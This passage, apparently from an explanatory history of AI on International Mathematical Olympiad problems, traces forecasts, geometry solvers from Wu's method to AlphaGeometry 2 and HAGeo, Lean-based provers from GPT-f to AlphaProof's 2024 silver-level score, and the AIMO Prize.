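His main worry was that a conventional theorem prover would win gold by solving the problems that suit machines in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less. He thought such a system would earn gold in 10 to 20% of years. The cutoffs from 2022 to 2025 were all higher, at 34, 32, 29 and 35, so an AI without partial credit needed five solutions every time. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems. He was right about that on the 2025 paper, but the models did not need to solve one to win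 gold.

People in the field also underestimated AI's progress. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's 2025 effort, recalled in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thread that in 2021 his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had made him forecast AI progress in mathematics. Wei predicted a score of 30% for July 2025 on MATH, a set of final-answer problems much easier than the IMO's, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had also paid professional forecasters to predict MATH scores. Within a year, the actual scores far exceeded their predictions.

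Those who were confident of gold in 2025 mostly expected it from a formal prover. Traders on Manifold pointed to AlphaProof, and one predicted that the winner would not be "just an LLM". Burnham's 70% forecast was explicitly for AlphaProof, and nearly all of that probability came from one scenario, in which the exam contained at most one hard combinatorics problem and AlphaProof ground out the rest. In Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), he had warned that such a medal might be uninformative, while a silver or gold from a language model would be a sign of real improvement. The exam matched his scenario, with a single hard combinatorics problem, P6, but language models writing in prose achieved the medal-level score, which he had not expected so soon.

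Even so, the choice of exam problems helped the AI systems. Epoch AI concluded that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. Using a chart of past difficulty ratings, one commenter in the *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* thread estimated the chance of a P3 that easy at 8%, the same number as Christiano's forecast. With an ordinary P3, the systems might have solved only four problems and missed gold, in which case Christiano would have gained his eighth of a bit.

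## Geometry solvers, from symbolic deduction to AlphaGeometry 2

One commenter on Christiano's bet expected algebraic methods to solve a contest's geometry problems. In January 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry made geometry the first IMO subject in which a machine came close to gold medallists, eighteen months before any system had a gold-level score on a whole IMO paper. AlphaGeometry relied mostly on step-by-step deduction, but a classical algebraic method performed almost as well.

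### Why geometry came first

Most olympiad geometry problems describe a figure and ask for a proof that some relation holds in it. A few relations cover most problems: three points lie on one line, four points lie on one circle, or two lengths or two angles are equal. AlphaGeometry's language had nine such relations. Olšák (2020) noted in *GeoLogic* that most geometry proofs are direct arguments without case analysis or complex logic.

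Checking also takes little computation. A program can give every point numerical coordinates and measure whether a claimed relation holds in the figure, which immediately rules out false claims. To prove a true claim, the program applies rules from a fixed list. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) attributes the scale of the early olympiad systems to such reliable symbolic checking, which let them produce large training sets and search widely.

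Lean was of little help at first because of the gaps in mathlib's geometry. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, reports that its developers could not practically state many geometry problems. Geometry researchers used small languages of their own. Take the problem of proving that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. In AlphaGeometry's language, the goal looks like this:

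```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

Each pair of letters names a line, so the goal is to prove that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

### Provers before neural networks

Herbert Gelernter presented the first geometry prover in 1959. It worked backwards from the goal and used a diagram to discard subgoals that were false in it. Later work split into algebraic methods and search methods.

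Wu Wen-Tsün's method, published in 1978, is the best-known algebraic one. It turns the figure into polynomial equations and checks that the conclusion follows from them. For the isosceles triangle, put B at (0, 0), C at (*c*, 0) and A at (*x*, *y*). The condition AB = AC becomes

*h* = *c*(2*x* − *c*) = 0,

and equality of the base angles becomes

*g* = *y*(*c* − 2*x*) = 0.

Multiplying out shows that *c* · *g* = −*y* · *h*. Since *h* = 0, *c* · *g* = 0, so *g* = 0 unless *c* = 0, which would mean that B and C were the same point. Wu's method finds such identities mechanically for much larger systems, along with side conditions like *c* ≠ 0. It can in principle settle any geometry statement that consists of equations, but the polynomials can exhaust a computer's memory, and the output is tedious to read.

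Search methods produce readable steps. One example is the deduction database that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang described in 2000. It starts with the facts in the problem and applies rules of the form "if these relations hold, so does this one" until they yield no new facts. If the goal is then among the facts, the program has a proof.

This fails when the proof needs a point that is not in the figure. A person may draw a midpoint or extend a line, and there are infinitely many such additions. Chou and his colleagues wrote 18 rules of thumb for adding points, alongside 75 rules of deduction.

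### How AlphaGeometry works

Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, combined a stronger version of the database with a language model that, during a search, only suggests new points.

Algebraic reasoning improved the database. Olympiad proofs are full of "angle chasing", which means adding and subtracting known angles to find another. Linear algebra handles this much better than the rules do. AlphaGeometry gives each line a variable for its direction, so that an equality of angles becomes an equation between differences of directions. Taking logarithms turns ratios of lengths into differences too. Suppose the program knows that *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*. The first equation gives *a* + *c* = 2*b* and the second gives *a* + *c* = 2*d*, so *b* = *d*. If these variables are directions, two lines are parallel. The program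 finds all such consequences by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, and passes them to the rules. The rules and the algebra take turns until neither yields anything new, usually within seconds.

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the whole loop with the isosceles triangle:

1. The symbolic engine starts from AB = AC, deduces what it can and stops without reaching the goal.
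2. The language model suggests a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine runs again with two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, since they share AD, so their angles at B and C are equal.
4. Because D lies on BC, these are the base angles of the original triangle, and the search ends.

On harder problems the loop repeats several times, and the program explores many suggestions at once using beam search, which keeps only the 512 most promising partial attempts at each round. A useless suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to an invalid proof, because the engine performs every deduction.

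The language model needed examples of useful constructions, but hardly any existed in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues generated them. A program drew nearly a billion random figures, and the engine deduced everything it could about each. For every fact found, a traceback procedure worked out the smallest part of the figure that the proof needed. In one example, the engine deduced that HA is perpendicular to BC. The proof used points D and E, which are not needed to draw HA or BC. The program therefore left D and E out of the problem and put them into the solution as constructions, so that the model had to learn to supply them.

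Generating the training data took 100,000 processors three days and yielded 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which contained at least one added point. The model trained on all 100 million, then again on the 9 million. None of the problems in the main test was among the 100 million theorems.

### The test on 30 problems

For that test, Trinh and colleagues translated IMO geometry problems set since 2000. About three quarters fitted the language, which gave 30 problems.

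| Solver | Solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, writing prose proofs | 0 |
| Gröbner bases (algebra) | 4 |
| Deduction database | 7 |
| Wu's method (algebra) | 10 |
| Deduction database with algebraic reasoning | 14 |
| The same, with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| The same, with points from human-written rules of thumb | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems and the average silver medallist 22.9. These figures are approximate because partial marks count as fractions of a problem, so that 4 out of 7 is 0.57. The contestants also had to read the problems in ordinary language. AlphaGeometry had 10,000 processors to share among the 30 problems, although it still solved 21 when its beam size was cut from 512 to 8.

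A coach of the US team marked the program's proofs for 2000 and 2015, the two years in which it had solved both geometry problems, and recommended full scores. These would have earned it 14 marks out of 42 in each year, enough for a medal.

### Wu's method again

Three months later, the figure of 10 for Wu's method looked too low. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) ran it on the same test with an older geometry program and solved 15 problems. They could not translate four of the 30 into that program's format, so it solved 15 of the 26 it attempted. Fourteen took under five seconds each on a laptop. On the problems it failed, the laptop ran out of memory within five minutes.

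The methods also failed on different problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run side by side without a language model, solved 21. Two of the 15 problems Wu's method solved were among the five that AlphaGeometry had missed, so those two systems together covered 27, more than the average gold medallist. Such combined totals slightly overstate a pair's ability, because nobody had fixed the pairing before seeing the results. Still, the 21 problems solved without a language model show that AlphaGeometry's lead over classical methods was about four problems, rather than the seven or more in the original table.

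### AlphaGeometry 2

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, changed every part of the system.

Work on AlphaGeometry 2 began with the language, which in the first version could express only 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The new version also covers questions that ask for the size of an angle, linear equations between angles or lengths, and statements about moving points ("when X moves along this line, Z stays on a fixed circle"). It also allows a point to satisfy more conditions than a simple drawing procedure can handle. For example, a problem may involve a triangle whose incentre I, the centre of its inscribed circle, satisfies IA = 2IB, and there is no general recipe for drawing one. The program starts from a rough figure and shifts the points numerically until every condition holds.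 The expanded language covers 88% of the problems.

The engine can now handle two names for the same point, which makes a common trick possible. Suppose lines *a* and *b* meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a given circle. The language model can suggest a second point X′ where *a* meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on *b*, then X and X′ coincide and the goal follows. The engine's average running time on a set of 25 problems also fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. Part of the gain came from a better search for similar triangles, which goes through all triples of points once, records the shape of each triangle and reports a pair whenever a shape recurs.

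The new language model was a version of Google's Gemini trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of these needed points added to the diagram, compared with 9% before. The model also received more information: the facts already deduced, the facts that would follow if the goal were true, and the relations that held numerically in the diagram. Several searches ran in parallel with different models and settings, and shared the facts they proved.

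The 25 contests contained 45 geometry problems, which Chervonyi and colleagues split into 50 statements. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42, compared with 27 for its predecessor and 40.9 for the average gold medallist. The engine alone solved 16. Of the 26 problems that needed added points, the model solved two when it gave only its most likely suggestion and nine when it gave 32 varied suggestions.

These were old problems, and the developers compared search settings on the same 50, so the score of 42 probably overstates the system's ability a little. The 2024 contest was a cleaner test, and the system solved P4 within 30 seconds of receiving it. The problem was to prove that two angles in different parts of a figure add up to 180°. Contestants would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry 2 added one point E, on the line from B through the incentre, chosen so that angle AEB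 is a right angle. This created two pairs of similar triangles that linked the two angles. Joseph Myers gave the proof seven marks, which counted towards the silver-level score that Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2 and AlphaProof earned together.

Translation still needed people. Gemini correctly put 33 of the 44 expressible problems into the geometry language, and specialists had to do the others.

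### Faster engines and fewer networks

Other groups reached similar scores with different mixtures of learning and search. In *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) solved all 30 problems of the original test with TongGeometry. Its second network, a value model, estimates how promising a partial attempt is, and they credited it with solving the two hardest problems.

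Luoxin Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt TongGeometry at ByteDance as Seed-Geometry, which they describe in *Seed-Prover*. They dropped the value model because its errors hurt the search once it was large, and their engine was about 100 times faster than the old one. Seed-Geometry solved 43 of the 50 statements, one more than AlphaGeometry 2, though it failed on problems that ask for a value. On 39 hard problems from IMO shortlists, it solved 22 and AlphaGeometry 2 solved 19, but the Google team had never attempted some of the 39. Seed-Geometry solved P2 of the 2025 IMO in two seconds, after a person had written the formal statement. It handled geometry for Seed-Prover, ByteDance's Lean system. *Aristotle* (2025) describes another Lean prover with a separate geometry program.

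Two projects tested how much the network contributes. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Newclid*, rebuilt AlphaGeometry's engine as open software, and with a plain systematic search it solved one of the five problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, removed the network. They made the engine about 20 times faster and let it add points at random, and it solved 25 of the 30 problems. Their full system, HAGeo, first adds points that form coincidences in the numerical diagram, such as three lines through one point or a midpoint that lies on a circle. HAGeo solved 28 problems, taking at most an hour and a half on each, on a 64-core machine without graphics processors.

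Duan and colleagues also found a mistake in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs, for P1 of the 2020 contest. One step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. They suspected a programming error and lowered the score to 24. The engine's proofs are guaranteed to be correct only if its code is correct, and it lacks the small, heavily used kernel that checks Lean proofs. For this reason, an IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's proofs by hand.

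Since most of the 30 problems are fairly easy by olympiad standards, the group collected 409 more with difficulty ratings from 1 to 7. HAGeo and the random method had 2,048 attempts at each problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
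| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

AlphaGeometry ran here with a much smaller beam than in its own paper, so that all the methods would use similar computing power, and it might have done better with more. Even so, much of what had looked like a learned skill at choosing points could be matched by trying enough points quickly. On harder problems, where the choice of points matters more, the network did no better than chance.

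A network can also learn from far less data. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a language model trained on only 100,000 synthetic problems. Paired with a symbolic solver, it solved 22 of the 30 problems. On a second set of 231 easier problems, it solved 223, compared with AlphaGeometry's 228.

Geometry has since moved into Lean. *MechGeo* (2026) presents a system that writes Lean statements, splits each problem into smaller parts, and proves them with algebraic methods similar to Wu's. For P1 of the 2008 IMO, the direct approach gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables. The system replaced them with six small sets, each with three equations and a side condition in 10 variables, and two further sets for the symmetry of the figure. It produced checked proofs of 43 past IMO problems, although experts first had to repair 14 of the formal statements. It also translated and proved P2 of the 2026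 IMO directly from the English text.

### What the geometry language leaves out

Six of the 50 statements could not be expressed in AlphaGeometry 2's language because they involve inequalities or an unspecified number of points. P6 of 2002 involves both, since it asks for a bound on a sum that depends on the distances between the centres of *n* circles of radius 1. The language also lacks solid geometry and non-linear equations. Two more problems, P6 of 2018 and P6 of 2023, can be expressed in the language, but the solver could not prove them. They call for techniques such as inversion, which turns lines into circles and back, and the engine has no rules for these techniques.

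A translation can also lose part of a problem. P1 of 2004 asks for a point on the side BC, between B and C, but AlphaGeometry's version asked only for a point on the line BC. The program found that this weaker statement holds under more general conditions than those in the original problem, which Trinh and colleagues reported as a small discovery. A contestant would still have to show that the point lies between B and C.

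Geometry accounted for 45 of the 150 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, so a perfect geometry solver would have averaged 12.6 marks out of 42 a year. In 2024, when P4 was the only geometry problem, the solver would have scored 7, well short of a bronze medal.

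## Formal provers, from GPT-f to AlphaProof's silver score in 2024

Algebra, number theory and combinatorics lack the short list of relations and rules that geometry programs can rely on, so programs for these subjects mostly work in a general proof assistant such as Lean. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean prover, solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 marks, one short of gold, but took up to three days.

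### How a program searches for a proof

A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics. At each step, Lean keeps a goal state, which lists the statements still to be proved and the facts available for proving them. A prover program reads the goal state and proposes a tactic. Lean either reports an error or applies the tactic and returns a new goal state. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

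Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, illustrate this with a small theorem about natural numbers: if *n* ≤ *m*, then *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*. Slightly shortened, their proof has three steps:

```
theorem add_right (m n k : ℕ) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ k ih => exact Nat.succ_le_succ ih
```

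1. The goal is *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*, and the only known fact, `h`, is that *n* ≤ *m*. The program proposes induction on *k*, which means proving the case *k* = 0 and then showing that each case follows from the one before. Lean replaces the goal with two new ones, *n* + 0 ≤ *m* + 0 and *n* + (*k* + 1) ≤ *m* + (*k* + 1). For the second goal it adds a fact, `ih`, that *n* + *k* ≤ *m* + *k*.
2. The first goal is the same as `h`, so `exact h` closes it.
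3. The second goal is `ih` with 1 added to both sides. A library theorem covers exactly this step, and no goals remain.

A real search proposes many tactics that fail. If the program tries `exact h` at the start, Lean reports an error and the program loses almost no time. Trying `apply Nat.le_of_eq` is worse. Lean accepts it, because equal numbers also satisfy ≤, but the new goal is *n* + *k* = *m* + *k*, which is false whenever *n* is smaller than *m*. The program gets no warning and may spend a long time on a goal that has no proof. Lample and colleagues see this as an important difference from chess and Go, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game.

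The program therefore keeps several partial proofs open. They form a search tree, with the theorem at the root and a branch for each tactic that Lean accepted. The tree grows fast. With 32 proposals at each goal, there are about 33,000 possible sequences of three tactics and about 10¹⁵ of ten. Most work on formal provers has been about choosing which branches to follow.

### GPT-f and a common test

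Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, used a language model to propose the tactics. Their prover, OpenAI's GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is to take a theorem from the library and substitute expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, GPT-f can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5 but leaves B open. The library's proof uses 4 + 1. A mechanical search has infinitely many expressions to choose from, just as a geometry program has infinitely many points to add, and a language model can narrow the choice to plausible ones.

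GPT-f learned from about 3 million proof steps in Metamath's library of some 38,000 theorems. For each goal, it generated 32 tactics, each with a probability. It scored each new goal by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, and always worked next on the open goal with the highest score. For example, a goal reached by two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.1, so GPT-f would first work on a goal reached by one step with probability 0.3. GPT-f proved 56% of the theorems held back for testing, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. The Metamath community also added some of its shorter proofs to the library.

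Performance on library theorems is a poor guide to contest ability, so Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) collected 488 contest problems and exercises into a shared test, *MiniF2F*. They named it after the Grand Challenge's formal-to-formal format and meant it as a step toward that challenge. Half the problems are for tuning and half for testing. The test half has 20 IMO problems, 60 from two easier US contests and 164 school and undergraduate exercises. Nearly all are algebra or number theory, because geometry and combinatorics were hard to state formally. Problems that ask the solver to "determine" an answer include that answer in the formal statement.

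On the test half, GPT-f solved 1.6% of the problems in Metamath and 29.2% in Lean, with similar amounts of computing. Zheng and colleagues mainly credited Lean's powerful tactics for the difference. One problem was to prove that *ab* ≤ 1 if *a*² + *b*² = 2. Lean's `nlinarith` tactic, which tries to derive an inequality by combining known ones, failed on its own. GPT-f called it with the hints that *a*², *b*² and (*a* − *b*)² are never negative. The last hint is enough, because (*a* − *b*)² = 2 − 2*ab*, and so 2 − 2*ab* ≥ 0. GPT-f only had to choose useful facts, and Lean did the algebra.

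Most of the proofs GPT-f found in Lean were short, and the average was 2.5 steps. A program with no neural network, which tried a fixed list of tactics in order, solved 18% of the test problems.

### Too few problems to practise on

Go programs had become superhuman by playing against themselves, which always gave them an opponent of about their own strength. A theorem prover has no opponent, and if a statement is too hard, every attempt fails and the program has no proof to learn from. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) therefore gave an OpenAI prover a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The prover searched for proofs, trained on the ones it found and searched again with the improved model. It proved the easy statements in the first rounds, and training on those proofs enabled it to prove harder ones.

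The researchers tested repeated retraining on 5,600 computer-generated inequalities at seven levels of complexity. At the top level, the prover that kept retraining solved six, while the same model without retraining solved none, however many attempts it made. For contest mathematics, they had to translate practice problems into Lean by hand. They produced 327, mostly from textbooks for school contests, and the prover solved 100.

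This training raised the prover's score on the miniF2F test only from 33.6% to 36.6%, or from about 82 problems to about 89, with 64 attempts at each problem. The prover also proved two statements adapted from IMO problems, a 1964 inequality about the sides of a triangle and a much weakened version of a 1961 problem, the second of which came from the half of miniF2F used for tuning. Polu and colleagues wrote that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps and were "still very far" from the best olympiad students.

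Meta's prover, which Lample and colleagues described three months later, chose its branches more carefully by using a second model to estimate the chance of finding a proof for each open goal. Because a proof has to close every subgoal that a tactic creates, the program multiplied the estimates for those subgoals to get a value for the tactic, and it updated these values during the search. The prover also trained continuously on its own searches. After a day, it had passed OpenAI's result on the miniF2F test with about a ninth of the training computation.

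| Prover | Year | Attempts per problem | Share of miniF2F test solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f in Metamath | 2021 | 8 | 1.6% |
| Fixed list of tactics in Lean, no neural network | 2021 | 1 | 18.0% |
| GPT-f in Lean | 2021 | 8 | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's prover before practice on new statements | 2022 | 64 | 33.6% |
| OpenAI's prover after practice | 2022 | 64 | 36.6% |
| Meta's prover | 2022 | 64 | 41.0% |

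These scores were a long way from a gold medal. A prover could solve 100 problems, or 41% of the test, without solving any of the 20 from the IMO. The test also supplied the final answers and included almost no combinatorics.

One of Meta's experiments anticipated AlphaProof. Lample and colleagues let the prover train on the tuning problems themselves, without their proofs, so that it could learn from failed searches and try the same problems again. Over the course of training it solved 58.6% of them, compared with 47.3% for OpenAI's prover, which had not trained on those problems.

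### How AlphaProof trained

Polu and colleagues had suggested that machine translation from prose might one day supply enough practice statements, and Google DeepMind later used this approach on a large scale. Its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that the company trained a version of Gemini to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, a process called autoformalization, starting with about a million problems. The AlphaProof paper, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues published in Nature in November 2025, gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, according to Nature Asia (2025), compared with OpenAI's 327.

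Some of the translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation can still be useful for practice because it is a precise statement, and Lean can check a proof of it. If a dropped condition makes the statement false, the prover can disprove it instead. For weeks before the contest, AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove its practice statements.

The method came from AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A network proposes moves and estimates how good each position is, a tree search uses both to look ahead, and the results of the search train the network. In AlphaProof the positions are Lean goal states and the moves are tactics. Training on each proof that Lean accepted made the network stronger for later searches.

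Unlike a move in chess, a tactic can create several goals at once. AlphaProof values such a tactic by its hardest subgoal, according to *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on an explanation by the co-author Julian Schrittwieser. This can lead to a different choice from Meta's method, which multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances of being proved. Suppose one tactic leaves two subgoals with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, and another leaves two with chances of 0.5 each. Multiplying favors the first tactic, by 0.27 to 0.25, but judging by the hardest subgoal favors the second, by 0.5 to 0.3.

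### Guessing the answer

People translated the contest problems into Lean for AlphaProof and into a geometry language for AlphaGeometry 2. Four of the problems (P1, P2, P5 and P6) required finding an answer as well as proving it, so AlphaProof needed candidate answers before it could attempt a proof.

In Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread opened by one of AlphaProof's developers, a reader of the paper wondered how anyone could have guessed that (1, 1) was the only solution to P2, as the Lean proof established. He then found and quoted the paper's explanation. The developers had given Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available model, a few hand-written examples and the ability to run Python code, and had it generate hundreds of candidate answers. These included the correct answers to all four problems.

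P1 is a good example of how the elimination works. It asked for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number *n*, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

is a multiple of *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is *x* rounded down to a whole number. One plausible wrong guess is "all whole numbers". It fails at α = 1 and *n* = 2, where the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd. Another is "only 0". It leaves out α = 2, for which the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2*n* = *n*(*n* + 1), always a multiple of *n*. A single example disproves each guess, and a prover can find such examples fairly easily. The correct answer is the even whole numbers. No example can disprove it, and proving it means ruling out every other real number.

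### Training during the contest

The Ars Technica article *DeepMind's latest* reports that after a few weeks of training, AlphaProof did well on most tests based on past school contests but still struggled with the hardest problems. Its developers therefore added test-time reinforcement learning, a stage that AlphaZero did not have. AlphaProof generates many variants of the problem it is trying to solve and runs its training loop again. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that the practice set for this stage contains only the target problem and its variants, instead of the 80 million general statements. Proofs of the easier variants improve the network on this one kind of problem, and the loop continues until the network can prove the original.

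For P1, a useful variant would be the same question for α between −1 and 1. Any other α differs from a number in that range by an even integer 2*k*. Subtracting 2*k* from α lowers the sum by *k* · *n*(*n* + 1), which is a multiple of *n*, so the property holds for both numbers or for neither. A prover that can solve the small case is therefore close to a complete solution. Many variants will be less helpful, but checking them in Lean takes little effort compared with having a person decide which ones deserve attention.

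The compute used in this stage was both training and test-time compute, because AlphaProof was learning while it tried to solve the problems. Contestants also try special cases and learn from them during the exam, but AlphaProof did this with many searches at once, for days.

### The 2024 paper, problem by problem

| Problem | Subject | System | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
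| P2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 |
| P3 | Combinatorics | No solution | 0 |
| P4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| P5 | Combinatorics | No solution | 0 |
| P6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 |
| Total | | | 28 of 42 |

P2 asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *aⁿ* + *b* and *bⁿ* + *a* stays the same once *n* is large enough. A short proof uses a number that the problem never mentions, M = *ab* + 1. There are arbitrarily large *n* for which *aⁿ* and *bⁿ* both leave remainder 1 when divided by M. For any such *n*, M divides both *aⁿ*⁻¹ + *b* and *bⁿ*⁻¹ + *a*, so it divides their greatest common divisor. When *n* is large enough, that divisor is the same for the next exponent, so M also divides *aⁿ* + *b*, which leaves the same remainder as *b* + 1. So *ab* + 1 divides *b* + 1, which forces *a* = 1, and the same argument with *a*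 and *b* swapped gives *b* = 1. The difficult step is thinking of M, much as GPT-f had to supply the 4 + 1.

Only five contestants solved P6, the hardest problem of the contest. It concerned functions *f* on the rational numbers such that, for all *x* and *y*, at least one of the equations *f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* and *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*) holds. The task was to find the greatest number of different values that *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) can take for one such function, which is two. Simple examples such as *f*(*x*) = *x* give only the value 0. A full solution needs a less obvious function, such as *f*(*x*) = 2⌈*x*⌉ − *x*, where ⌈*x*⌉ is *x* rounded up, for which the sum is 0 when *r* is a whole number and 2 otherwise. It also needs a proof that no such function gives more than two values.

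Timothy Gowers, who has won both an IMO gold medal and the Fields Medal, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers under the IMO's scoring rules. Gowers was impressed that the program could find a non-obvious construction, which he called "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Since Lean had already checked AlphaProof's proofs, the markers had much less to decide than they would with prose. In a June 2025 thread on the Lean community's Zulip chat, Myers wrote that formal entries are easier to mark if they can score only 0 or 7, as long as the formal statements are correct and someone has dealt with the answers to "determine" problems.

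Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. On P5, Gemini's guesses included the correct answer, but AlphaProof did not find a proof. One mark on either problem would have raised the total to 29, a gold-level score. An unfinished Lean proof earned nothing, but a contestant can sometimes get a mark for a good idea in an unfinished solution. Myers wrote, however, that partial credit is hard to get on a P3.

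### Three days and four and a half hours

Google DeepMind reported that its systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The quick one was presumably P4, which AlphaGeometry 2 solved in less than half a minute after receiving the formal statement. Three days is 16 times the 4.5 hours contestants get for three problems.

When Wieser (2024) announced the result to Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Kevin Buzzard asked whether a system that spent three days on one problem could claim a silver medal, since the students would also have solved far more with that much time. He added that the result "hammers SOTA", meaning it was far ahead of the previous state of the art.

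Both comments are fair. The time limit is a large part of what makes the IMO hard for people, and AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 did not score their 28 points within the nine hours contestants get. They also exceeded the time limits of the Grand Challenge and of Christiano's bet. But two years earlier the best provers could not chain more than a few steps, and more time would not have let them solve P6. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024), Pushmeet Kohli, who led Google DeepMind's work on AI for science, told reporters that no AI system had ever had a high success rate on problems of this kind.

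The elapsed time also understates the difference in resources. Google DeepMind's announcement does not give the number of processors, so the three days could represent a very large amount of computation. More machines would not necessarily have brought the time under four and a half hours. Searches can run in parallel, but each round of test-time training starts from the network that the previous round produced. Specialists also rewrote the problems in AlphaProof's formal language, and a second program could run code to look for answers, both forms of help that the rules deny to contestants. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the published paper's statement that the silver-level score came "after several days of computation".

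After the contest, formal provers looked like the natural route to gold, since they had come within one point of it and the main complaint was that they were slow. Lemmata's *alphaproof and the imo* suggested that AlphaProof might be easier to scale up than other systems because a program checks its proofs, and that it might surprise people at the 2025 IMO. But Google DeepMind had also tried the 2024 problems with a Gemini-based system that read them in English, without translation into Lean. The company published no score for that system and said only that the results "showed great promise". In 2025 Google DeepMind reached gold with a system that wrote its proofs in prose.

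## The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize and open models

XTX Markets launched the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize on 27 November 2023. XTX Markets' *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* describes a $10 million fund. Half is for an AI that performs at the standard of an IMO gold medal, on condition that its developers share it with the public, and the other half is for progress prizes. Three progress prize contests have followed. The winners of the first two answered 29 and 34 out of 50 questions correctly, and the top score on the third contest's leaderboard reached 46 in 2026.

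### The terms of the Grand Prize

To win the award, a model must reach gold standard in an approved competition. The design principles in AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* also require it to read the problems in the same form as contestants and write solutions that people can read, so that an expert panel can mark them by ordinary olympiad standards. Its developers must have followed a "public sharing protocol" by the time of the award.

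An entrant may still use Lean to get from the problem to the written solution. The prize is independent of the Grand Challenge and the IMO, but some of the same people are involved. According to the AIMO Prize's *Updates*, de Moura and Buzzard joined an advisory committee that already included Gowers and Terence Tao, another Fields medallist.

Renshaw (2023) welcomed the sharing condition in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, posted on the Lean forum within hours of the launch. Jason Rute asked what the sharing protocol was and how much computing an entrant could use. He also imagined a technology company winning IMO gold and publishing in Nature with a system that didn't qualify for the prize because parts of it were proprietary. In his scenario, other teams would then rush to reproduce the result publicly for the prize money. Renshaw thought that would be a good outcome. Joseph Myers suggested limiting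 the length of solutions, since a computer could produce a 1,000-page proof that no contestant could write in four and a half hours.

### Fifty whole numbers

The Progress Prizes are much simpler to mark than the Grand Prize. They run on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Entrants submit a program, which Kaggle runs on new problems with fixed hardware and a time limit. The program returns a whole number for each problem and scores a point if the number is right. In the third contest the number could be anything from 0 to 99,999, so a blind guess was very unlikely to be right. The problems came one at a time, in random order.

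Each contest has two sets of 50 problems. Scores on the public set appear on a leaderboard during the contest, and scores on the private set decide the final ranking. All the problems are text, so even the geometry questions come without diagrams, according to *02 Data Understanding*, a participant's notes on the first contest.

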